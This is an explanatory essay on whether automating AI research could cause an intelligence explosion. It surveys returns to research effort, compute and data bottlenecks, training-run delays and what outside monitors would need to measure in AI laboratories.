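# The limits on an intelligence explosion and the monitoring of automated AI research

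## What an intelligence explosion is and what AI research runs on

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems accelerate AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) starts from this passage, and much of the later argument is about whether an explosion is as certain as Good claimed.

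The question has become practical because AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. They also do a growing part of AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces new AI systems, from ideas and code to experiments and training. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) addressed policymakers on the subject in September 2026. Its 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, the economist Anton Korinek, and staff of AI companies, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. They hold that AI systems are on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI R&D within a few years, and that the preliminary evidence is consistent with an explosion following. They do not claim that one has begun.

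They advise governments to prioritize finding out how far companies have automated AI R&D, developing ways to direct and limit an explosion, and preparing society for its effects. The signatories include people inside the leading laboratories, who see the work first-hand. This gives the advice some weight, but the forecasts are still no more reliable than the data behind them.

### The feedback loop

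In an intelligence explosion, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at AI R&D. The larger workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Earlier technologies had similar loops (better chips run better chip-design tools), but people did most of the work in each cycle. In this loop, people's share of the work shrinks with each cycle, so each advance in software speeds up more of the process.

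Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands it employs today. OpenAI's computing power for running models could produce about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researcher-days of work per day, or 2 million to 200 million with a tenfold margin in either direction. The calculation assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as current ones and that no computing power is reserved for paying customers. The copies may also duplicate one another's work, so 20 million of them would not be equivalent to 20 million independent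 researchers. The estimate is best read as an upper range for labour supply, and it does not directly indicate how fast discoveries would come.

The loop can still be weak. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a condition for it to speed itself up. They measure algorithmic efficiency by how little training compute (computing power spent on building a model) a given level of capability requires. Better algorithms affect the flow of further improvements along two paths. One is direct: existing discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find. The other runs through AI itself, as better algorithms yield more capable systems and these find more improvements. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows a one per cent change in an input. In symbols, with *A* for algorithmic efficiency, *Ȧ* for the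 flow of improvements and *C* for AI capabilities, progress speeds up when

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

The growth rate rises only if the flow of improvements grows faster than the stock, so the sum has to exceed 1. Suppose that a one per cent gain in efficiency raises the flow by 0.3 per cent directly and by 0.5 per cent through more capable AI. The sum is 0.8, so the growth rate falls despite the feedback. If the second figure is 0.8 instead, the sum is 1.1, and each gain makes the next proportional gain come sooner.

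### Software, chip technology and chip production

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI systems improve algorithms, training data and the methods for getting more out of a finished model. In the chip-technology loop, they do the research of firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that the same factories turn out better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI systems and robots build and run the factories and also mine the raw materials.

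The delays differ greatly. Training a leading model takes about three months, refining it afterward takes much less, and laboratories can use the better model in research almost at once. Factories have to adopt new chip technology and then need many months to produce a large stock of chips. Building a new factory takes years. Software work is also entirely digital, and the laboratories already have records of their own work that they can use to train AI to replace it. The software loop would therefore probably start first and run fastest.

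A software-driven intelligence explosion comes from better algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stays roughly constant. It would be the fastest of the three kinds, but current estimates also make it the least likely. In March 2025 Davidson and colleagues gave the software loop by itself about a 50 per cent chance of producing accelerating progress after full automation, the chip-technology loop about 65 per cent and the chip-production loop about 80 per cent. They call these numbers very rough, and they set aside regulation and conflict.

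*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) splits recent growth in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, into three factors. Each year, better hardware gives about 1.5 times more computing per dollar, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms become about 3 times more efficient. Together these give a yearly gain of roughly elevenfold. If the number of chips were fixed, only the gain from algorithms would remain, and software progress would have to run about 2.2 times as fast as now, measured in doublings per year, to keep up the present overall pace. Other estimates of algorithmic progress go as high as tenfold a year, and at that rate software alone would nearly match the elevenfold gain.

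### From an idea to a trained model

AI research uses human labour, AI labour, compute, data and calendar time. Compute is divided into training compute, which builds models, experiment compute, which tests ideas, and inference compute, which runs finished models, including those that do research. The amount of AI labour therefore depends on how capable the models are and how much inference compute the company allocates to them.

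For example, a researcher or an AI system might use earlier results to propose a change to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. The change might allow the model to reach the same performance with less compute. Somebody then decides whether to test it. Researchers call the ability to make this decision well "taste". So far the project has used human labour, some inference compute and very little time.

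AI agents then write and debug the code, which takes more inference compute and perhaps a person's attention. Next, the team trains small models with and without the change and compares them, which requires experiment compute, data and time for the runs to finish. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so the team repeats the comparison at larger sizes and extrapolates. It drops many candidates along the way. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90 per cent of its R&D compute in 2024 on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs.

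If the change holds up, the company combines it with many others in one large training run, which uses most of the training compute and a lot of data and can last three months or more. The model then trains further by attempting problems with checkable answers and learning from its successful attempts, which produces part of its own training data. The finished system then works on the next round of ideas.

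AI labour speeds up some of these stages more than others. If coding took two weeks of a twenty-week project, instant coding would save a tenth of the time. To save much more, AI systems would have to pick better ideas, so that fewer experiments fail, or find tests that need less compute and time. Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could prevent such savings: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take time.

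### Automation, acceleration and explosion

Under partial automation, AI systems do some of the research and people do the rest, which can already speed up the work. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores were rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and that people still directed the work.

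Yet partial automation may stall well short of full automation. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt" in which AI helps with only one of two necessary processes. If each process uses half of the compute, reducing the compute needed for one to zero doubles overall efficiency, but there is no further gain until AI systems begin to improve the other.

Full automation means that AI systems do all of the research work. This removes the shortage of human labour but leaves the other frictions in place. If each discovery makes the next one sufficiently harder to find, progress under an all-AI workforce will speed up at first and then slow down. In the technical literature, *r* denotes the returns to research effort, which must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. A company that could automate fully may still keep people in their jobs out of habit or because a regulator requires it.

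Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. The definition sets no minimum speed. The growth rate could rise slowly for years, or rise for a few months and then reach a limit, without ever fitting years of progress into months. The acceleration could also be confined to certain tasks. For example, AI systems might become very good at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the answer, but hardly improve at tasks that depend on slow feedback from the physical world.

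Sources differ on whether an intelligence explosion requires self-sustaining acceleration. Chan and colleagues say that the software-driven kind does. Davidson and colleagues allow for an explosion without it, in which replacing people with AI might make progress many times faster in a single step, after which the pace stays level. A large enough step would fit the ordinary definition, in which years of progress happen in months. Cunningham and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Equations can have this property, but physical limits would stop any real system before it reached infinity.

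"Recursive self-improvement" is an even looser term. A research note by METR staff identifies three uses. Some writers apply the term to any feedback from AI capabilities to AI research. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth. Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use it for a system that designs and develops its own successor without people. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) records that Clark has used both a "maximalist" sense, meaning the autonomous successor, and a "prosaic" sense, meaning a compounding speed-up in the laboratories' productivity. A company could truthfully affirm recursive self-improvement in the prosaic sense while denying it in the maximalist sense, so a disclosure rule that uses the term would need to define it.

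### Which constraints, and who can see them

Asking whether an intelligence explosion would face "the same constraints" as AI research today raises two questions, because "constraints" can mean either the practical limits on research just described or the rules and procedures that governments and companies wrote for gradual progress, which leaves time to notice a new capability, test it and legislate. Chan and colleagues expect an explosion to outpace normal policymaking, so they want measures ready in advance.

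AI rules often depend on practical limits. A requirement to test models before release works tolerably well while the strongest models are the ones that reach the public. According to Inc. Russia, the UK's AI Security Institute warned the prime minister in a letter published on 30 November 2026 that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. Similarly, a three-month training run gives an outside examiner three months, though no law provides for that time. If developers learn to improve one model continually, examiners will lose that interval.

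An input to research is the binding constraint when adding more of the other inputs would help little without more of it. The binding constraint sets the pace of research, so it is the one a monitor most needs to measure. If that constraint is experiment compute, progress follows the supply of chips, which sit in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Outsiders can estimate the total supply, and a government could limit it. But outsiders cannot easily tell how a company divides its chips between experiments, training and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the inference compute that goes into research.

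If human judgement limits the pace of AI research, monitors need to know which decisions people still make and how long these take, and staff numbers are a poor guide to either. Diminishing returns can be detected only by comparing research effort with the improvements it produces, and both figures are in company accounts and experiment logs. Data has also become harder to track as developers move from internet text to material that their own models generate. If elapsed time is the limit, monitors need to know how long each development cycle takes, from one model to the successor it helps to build.

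An intelligence explosion in software alone is the hardest kind for an outsider to detect, because it need not involve new chips or factories. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that a research system can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification. Speed alone is therefore weak evidence of self-amplification, and a monitor has to look at how much each improvement contributes to the next. The evidence for that is inside the laboratories, and outside examiners who are given access may not be able to publish it. Anthropic gave examiners sensitive internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's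 work harder to check, but defended the redactions because explaining what drives the speed-up could show competitors how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

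## Diminishing returns and elapsed time

Researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so later gains of the same size take more work. The standard study of this is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. According to Chan and colleagues' summary of the evidence, fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed substantially more research labour to maintain the same rate of progress. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. After full automation, the AI workforce could grow as much within months or years, even if software improved no faster than it does now.

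AI research gets harder too. Algorithms have improved a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years. But companies have needed ever more staff and chips to make such gains. In the estimates Cunningham and colleagues use, research staff, experiment compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow about threefold a year. Some kinds of improvement also have little room left. For example, if the code that runs a chip's calculations already reaches half of the maximum speed, better code can at most double it.

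No company can triple its staff every year for long. In a software-driven intelligence explosion, growth in AI labour would have to replace growth in staff and chips and outpace the rising difficulty of the work.

### When progress speeds up

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, uses a toy model to show how progress can either slow down or speed up. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, the resulting four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If the second doubling takes only three papers, however,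 the two researchers need a month and a half, and if the papers required keep rising by 50 per cent each time, every later interval is shorter still. The threshold is a doubling of the papers required each time, which keeps the intervals equal.

Chan and colleagues describe the same race with an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and *E* is effective research labour, which counts people and AI systems by how much research they can do. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra labour helps. At λ = 1, doubling the labour doubles the speed of improvement. At lower values it helps less, because researchers partly duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. For simplicity, the equation leaves out limits on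 compute and data.

Acceleration means that the growth rate of software rises, so the next step is to divide both sides by *A*:

(1/A) × dA/dt = E^λ / A^β

If the workforce stays the same size and β is positive, the growth rate falls as *A* rises. Full automation ties the workforce to the software. Suppose that an improvement halves the compute needed to run one AI researcher. The same chips can then run twice as many, so *E* doubles when *A* does. In symbols, E = kA for some constant k, and the growth rate becomes

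(1/A) × dA/dt = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate of *A* rises with *A* only if λ is greater than β. The returns to research effort, *r*, are the ratio λ/β, so the growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r equals 1, and falls if r is below 1. This result is a special case of the condition that Cunningham and colleagues give for a feedback loop to accelerate. The direct path from existing discoveries to new ones contributes 1−β, the path through AI labour contributes λ, and the two add up to more than 1 exactly when λ exceeds β.

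The weakest step is the assumption that labour grows in proportion to software quality. This is natural when an improvement makes AI researchers cheaper to run. When it makes them more capable, estimating the growth in labour requires a judgement about how many extra researchers the gain is worth. Chan and colleagues again assume proportionality, but call this "potentially questionable". A very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, in which case capability gains would add more to the workforce than the equation allows.

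### A faster path and a slower one

In a worked example, Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.4. The difference between the exponents is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long training efficiency takes to double. The next three take 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months, and the ninth takes about two weeks.

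The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings, which take about 17 months in total. By then the software is about 500 times better, and progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

If the equation held forever, infinitely many doublings would occur within about 19 months, a point less than two months after the tenfold mark. No real system could do this. The returns to research effort must drop below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits, and nobody knows how much progress would come before that.

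The example also depends on an unusually high λ. At 1.40, twice as many researchers working at the same time make about 2.6 times as much progress, so they help one another more than they get in one another's way. Forethought's later work uses 0.6. The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. If r stays the same and λ is 0.6, the same arithmetic gives about 37 months to reach a tenfold pace, and the software has to improve about a millionfold in that time. Limits therefore have much more opportunity to interrupt the process.

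Forethought's March 2025 report starts the r = 0.7 case with a software doubling time of one month, because full automation would suddenly increase research labour. Each doubling then takes about 35 per cent longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software improves roughly thirtyfold in a little under a year and much more slowly afterward. Forethought very roughly compares that first year's progress to the current annual improvement in leading AI systems from software, hardware and spending combined.

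The slower path is ahead at first, because the 17-month example starts at today's pace with no initial jump and software completes fewer than four doublings in the first year. An r below 1 therefore rules out self-sustaining acceleration but still allows a year of very fast progress. If a government froze the supply of chips at the moment of full automation, systems that already match human researchers could still improve for roughly another year at about the current overall rate.

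### Estimates of r

Nobody has observed a fully automated AI laboratory, so researchers estimate r from the history of human research. They compare the growth of an output, usually training efficiency, with the growth of research labour. If software efficiency doubles 1.4 times for each doubling of cumulative research effort, r is 1.4.

Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate's data and assumptions are "shakier than most people realize". Their own estimates support this. Chan and colleagues, who base the 17-month example on averages of these estimates, report central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, with 90 per cent credible intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the third interval lies entirely above the threshold, and the second, which is the widest, is consistent with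 both a rapid fade and an extremely fast explosion.

Estimates for other fields vary just as much. The March report by Forethought collects central estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles called satisfiability problems. Forethought gives most weight to image recognition, where the estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4.

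Growing compute probably pushes these estimates up. Over the period they cover, researchers gained access to far more chips, which let them test more ideas and made some ideas useful for the first time. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high training compute but relatively small ones at low. Crediting all of the improvement to research labour therefore overstates what labour could do with a fixed stock of chips.

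In the appendix to their paper, Cunningham and colleagues show how serious this could be. They cite a finding by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic progress in the main phase of training was about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales and only 1.5-fold at small ones. In an extreme version, better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them, so the amount of compute limits capabilities however good the algorithms become.

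Other omissions push the estimates down. Most leave out post-training, the work on a model after its main training phase, and better "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. They also measure the compute needed to train a model, although the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run each one. It is unknown whether r is similar for efficiency in training models and in running them.

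The count of research labour is also poor. Ho and Whitfill count the different authors who have published in a field. A narrow definition of the field misses people in neighbouring areas whose work contributed, while a broad one includes people who contributed nothing. Either error distorts r if the number of people counted grew at a different rate from the number who contributed. Chan and colleagues point out a further weakness, which is that economists have tested the mathematical models on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in an explosion.

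Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) tries to correct for several of these problems, starting from the image-recognition estimate of 1.4:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterward |
|---|---|
| Better training also produces more capable AI researchers | 2.8 |
| Post-training improvements add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
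| Researchers can no longer collect easy gains at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns will have worsened by 2030 | 1.2 |

Each step has a reason, but its size is largely a matter of judgement. For example, the first adjustment doubles r because Forethought treats a doubling of training efficiency as equivalent to two doublings of the AI workforce. Small machine-learning experiments suggested about 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5. Without this adjustment, r would be about 0.9 even before the last reduction. The final value of 1.2 is therefore weak evidence that r is above 1. Forethought's own range is 0.4 to 3.6.

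### How much progress an explosion could bring

To forecast the size of an explosion, Forethought simulates what happens after a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, while its stock of chips stays constant. Each simulation draws values for the initial speed-up from automation, the benefit of parallel labour, the distance to the limits of software, and r. As software approaches those limits, r falls steadily toward zero, so even a strong acceleration ends.

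The forecast gives a probability of about 60 per cent that the explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20 per cent that it compresses more than ten. The probabilities of compressing the same amounts into four months or less are about 40 and 10 per cent. A "year of progress" means a year at the recent overall rate, and Forethought attributes half of that rate to growing compute. Three years of progress from software alone therefore require six years' worth of software improvements.

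The 60 per cent figure depends heavily on the initial jump. Forethought's median assumption is that full automation immediately makes software progress eight times faster. Since software accounted for half of recent progress, this is about four times the recent overall pace. Three years of progress would then take nine months, even with no further acceleration. The size of the jump is uncertain. Five researchers, asked about the total speed-up in AI progress, gave answers from twofold to twentyfold, which Forethought converts to an average of about tenfold for software. It chose a lower median partly because earlier AI systems would already have made some of the easy improvements.

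For ten years of progress to happen in one, returns have to stay high and the limits of software have to be more than ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) away. Forethought assumes they are six to 16 orders of magnitude away. It starts with an estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime, and assumes that training the first AI system that can fully automate AI research takes 10^28. This suggests room for a ten-thousandfold improvement before AI learns as efficiently as people do. Forethought then adds four to ten orders of magnitude for better data, better learning algorithms and freedom from the brain's physical constraints. These additions involve a lot of guesswork, and Forethought puts little faith in the specific numbers.

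In a variant of the simulation where AI speeds up research gradually before full automation, the chance of ten years of progress within one year rises to 32 per cent, because the simulation starts earlier, with higher returns and more room for improvement. The chance of three years of progress within one year hardly changes.

A METR survey in August 2025 produced lower figures for a different question. Cunningham and colleagues report that its experts gave a median probability of 20 per cent that growth in effective compute would accelerate threefold by 2029, and that its superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave 8 per cent. Those figures include the chance that full automation will not arrive by then, whereas Forethought's assume full automation.

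### How strong the feedback is now

The equation with r describes a laboratory after full automation. To model the present, when people still do part of the work, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities: how much algorithmic efficiency grows when research effort grows, how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. AI progress speeds itself up if the product is above 1.

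Cunningham and colleagues put the first response at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. This resembles r, but their measure of research effort includes chips as well as labour. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes for each model from many benchmarks. In past models, doubling training compute seems to have added about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same.

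For the loop to continue, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort in turn, or raise research productivity by about 15 per cent per ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if its research became 15 per cent more productive when it switched models.

The observed gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive, but in 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If the reported figure is right, productivity rose by about 9 per cent per point, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself but that the feedback is getting stronger.

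This conclusion is sensitive to numbers that outsiders do not know well. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as the highest estimates suggest, the first response is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent per point, below the 9 per cent observed. But research effort may have grown faster than threefold a year, which would lower the first response and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation is more useful for identifying what laboratories would have to measure than for estimating where they stand.

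### Work that has to happen in sequence

In the basic equation, a larger workforce always makes progress faster, with no upper limit. At λ = 0.6, a million times as many researchers make progress about 4,000 times as fast. But some steps in real research have to happen in sequence. A team may need the result of one experiment before it can design the next, and adding researchers cannot make the first experiment finish sooner.

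The economist Philip Trammell develops this objection in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026), and Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains its implications. In the conventional model, returns are high enough for the feedback loop to explode if the quality of algorithms has historically grown faster than the research inputs behind it. A limit on parallel work adds another parameter, so those growth rates are no longer enough to predict whether the loop will explode. Past research also provides little evidence of where the limit is, since no AI company has yet had the equivalent of millions of researchers.

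Making AI researchers think faster would speed up software progress more than adding copies of them. In one Forethought calculation, having 30 times as many researchers would make progress about 2.8 times as fast, while having researchers who think 30 times as fast would make it about 5.5 times as fast. Faster thinking shortens every step of reasoning, including steps that have to happen in order, but not an experiment that has to run for a week. A faster researcher may still find a way to learn the same thing in a day.

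The time between rounds of improvement also matters. Toby Ord analyzes its role theoretically in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which Chan and colleagues cite. Burtsev derives a ceiling on growth from the length of the development cycle. His model divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research gets harder to get a "reproduction number", and improvements amplify themselves if this number is above 1. If it is 1.5, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most half in each cycle, however many researchers and chips the company adds. At that maximum rate, the effect doubles in about ten months if the cycle lasts six months, and in less than two months if the cycle lasts one.

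Burtsev also shows that such a phase can end as research gets harder. The reproduction number falls, and once it is below 1, further improvements die out over successive cycles. A new approach to building AI could raise the number again.

### Training runs

Training a new model is the longest fixed step in AI research and can take three months or more. The 17-month example leaves out this time, even though its software doubles in less than three months from the third doubling onward. If every doubling had to wait for a new three-month run, progress would never exceed one and a half times its starting pace. A company could go faster by putting several doublings into each new model, but its AI researchers would get those gains only when the run finished, which would slow the feedback.

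Companies can keep improving an existing model through post-training, better prompts and better scaffolding. They can also make it cheaper to run, which lets them use more AI researchers without a new training run. But Forethought warns that these gains may diminish quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

A company could also use some of its efficiency gains to finish training sooner. In Forethought's example, training becomes thirty times more efficient, so the company could shorten a two-month run to about 20 days and still train with the equivalent of ten times as much compute. If it did this repeatedly, runs could become very short. Forethought expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

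In one version of Forethought's later simulations, training time halves whenever the pace of software progress doubles. The company uses part of its software improvements to shorten training, so progress accelerates more slowly. The chance of three years of progress within one year is 57 per cent in this version and 56 per cent when no improvements are used this way. This gives less support to the idea of a fast explosion than it seems to, because companies in the simulation can always shorten training enough to keep up, so it does not test what happens if they reach a minimum length. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far slow processes would hold AI research back.

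Still, three months is probably not the minimum length for a training run. Companies choose the length of a run by weighing the benefit of an earlier model against the cost of the chips needed to train it sooner. If rivals' models improved every few weeks, a three-month run could produce a model that was out of date by the time it was finished, so companies would have a strong reason to accept shorter runs.

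### What would change under automation

Diminishing returns would remain after full automation, and a fixed stock of chips could make them steeper. But an automated laboratory would gain labour from its own software instead of having to hire it. Most central estimates of r suggest that this would be enough to accelerate progress, though they are too uncertain to rule out progress slowing down. It would be unwise to rely on diminishing returns to prevent an explosion, or to assume, as Good did, that automation would certainly cause one.

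Elapsed time is a firmer constraint at first, because a training run or a long experiment takes just as long when AI systems design it. This constraint would weaken as companies learned to improve models without retraining them or to train them faster. Internal records of how long each development cycle takes would show this.

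## Compute and data for experiments

Researchers rarely know in advance whether a change to a model will help, and testing it takes chips. In a software-driven intelligence explosion, the AI workforce might grow a thousandfold while the stock of chips stays roughly constant. Each researcher would then have about a thousandth as much computing power for experiments as before, and most ideas would have to wait to be tested.

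A larger workforce could get more out of each experiment by designing it better or stopping it once the result is clear. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the sceptics' reply that more labour adds nothing once researchers use the chips as well as anyone can. By then, they argue, the easy improvements are gone, so each new one takes more experiments than the last and progress slows. How soon this happens depends on how far thinking can replace testing.

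### A ceiling on the pace of research

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Forethought applies it to AI research:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1−α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is compute and *L* is research labour, including AI labour. All three equal 1 today. The weight α measures how much the pace currently depends on compute, and ρ measures how easily labour can replace compute. When ρ is 1, the two are interchangeable. When ρ is below 0, they are complements, so a shortage of one limits the pace however much there is of the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1−ρ) and is below 1 whenever ρ is negative.

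Suppose that ρ is −0.2, the weights are equal and compute stays at 1. As labour grows, L^−0.2 shrinks toward zero, leaving only the compute term inside the brackets. The pace therefore approaches 0.5^(−5), which is 2^5, or 32, so an unlimited number of perfect researchers would make software progress at most 32 times as fast as now. As ρ approaches 0, the exponent grows in magnitude without limit and the ceiling disappears.

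| ρ | σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | none |

According to Forethought, economic studies of other industries put ρ between about −1.2 and −0.15, which corresponds to ceilings of about 2 to 100. Researchers at Epoch AI used an estimate for American manufacturing, about −0.4, to argue that an explosion in software alone would soon stall. Forethought thinks that ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, and that differences within this range matter little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That threshold seems too high, because with 1,000 times the labour, the pace at ρ = 0 is already three times the pace at ρ = −0.2.

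The ceiling also depends heavily on the weights, which Forethought sets equal for convenience. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its research budget efficiently, each input's weight equals its share of the spending. They cite an estimate that salaries account for about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute has the other two thirds of the weight, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to about 8. This is only a rough indication, because the cost estimate covers more than experiments.

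A ceiling on the pace of software progress would not necessarily prevent an intelligence explosion. At 32 times the present pace, a year's worth of progress would take about eleven days. Progress would stop accelerating at the ceiling, and diminishing returns would then slow it. Before it slowed, years of progress could fit into months if the ceiling were 32 times the present pace, but not if it were only twice the present pace.

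### Two estimates from the same companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI companies. Whitfill and Wu start by working out the conditions under which software progress would accelerate without limit if algorithms alone improved. Their equation uses the same β (rising difficulty) and λ (the benefit of extra effort) as the equation behind r.

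If σ is above 1, AI labour can make up for the fixed compute, and the condition is again that λ exceeds β, or that r exceeds 1. If σ is exactly 1, only the labour part of the effort grows, so with equal weights λ must be more than twice β. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps the total effort, and acceleration can continue only if β is negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software advances. A constant staff of human researchers could then already produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

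The data used to estimate σ cover OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that wants to limit its costs will use more compute per employee. The size of this response indicates how well compute can replace people. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute and the company uses 2 per cent more compute per employee in response, σ is 2.

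The first version of the model uses labour and raw compute as inputs. Its estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. The second version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments that a company can run near the scale of its largest models, and the estimate falls to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

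The two versions give different results because, relative to wages, the price of computing fell sharply while the price of an experiment rose. Companies bought so much more computing that the share of spending on staff fell, which is what one would expect if compute easily replaces labour. But the largest training runs grew faster than computing got cheaper, so an experiment at a fixed fraction of their size became more expensive. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as one would expect if they could not replace experiments with more staff.

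Neither estimate is very reliable, because there are fewer than 30 observations and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. An error in the level of this ratio would matter little, because the method relies on changes over time. But a constant ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

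Their checks do not settle the matter either. Using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, gives estimates of 2.30 and −0.01. A different way of calculating compute prices lowers the first estimate to 0.89. They call this qualitatively similar, but it falls just on the complements side of 1 and would imply a ceiling of about 300 with equal weights.

The first version has better data behind it. The best argument for the second is that accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, described the findings as inconclusive.

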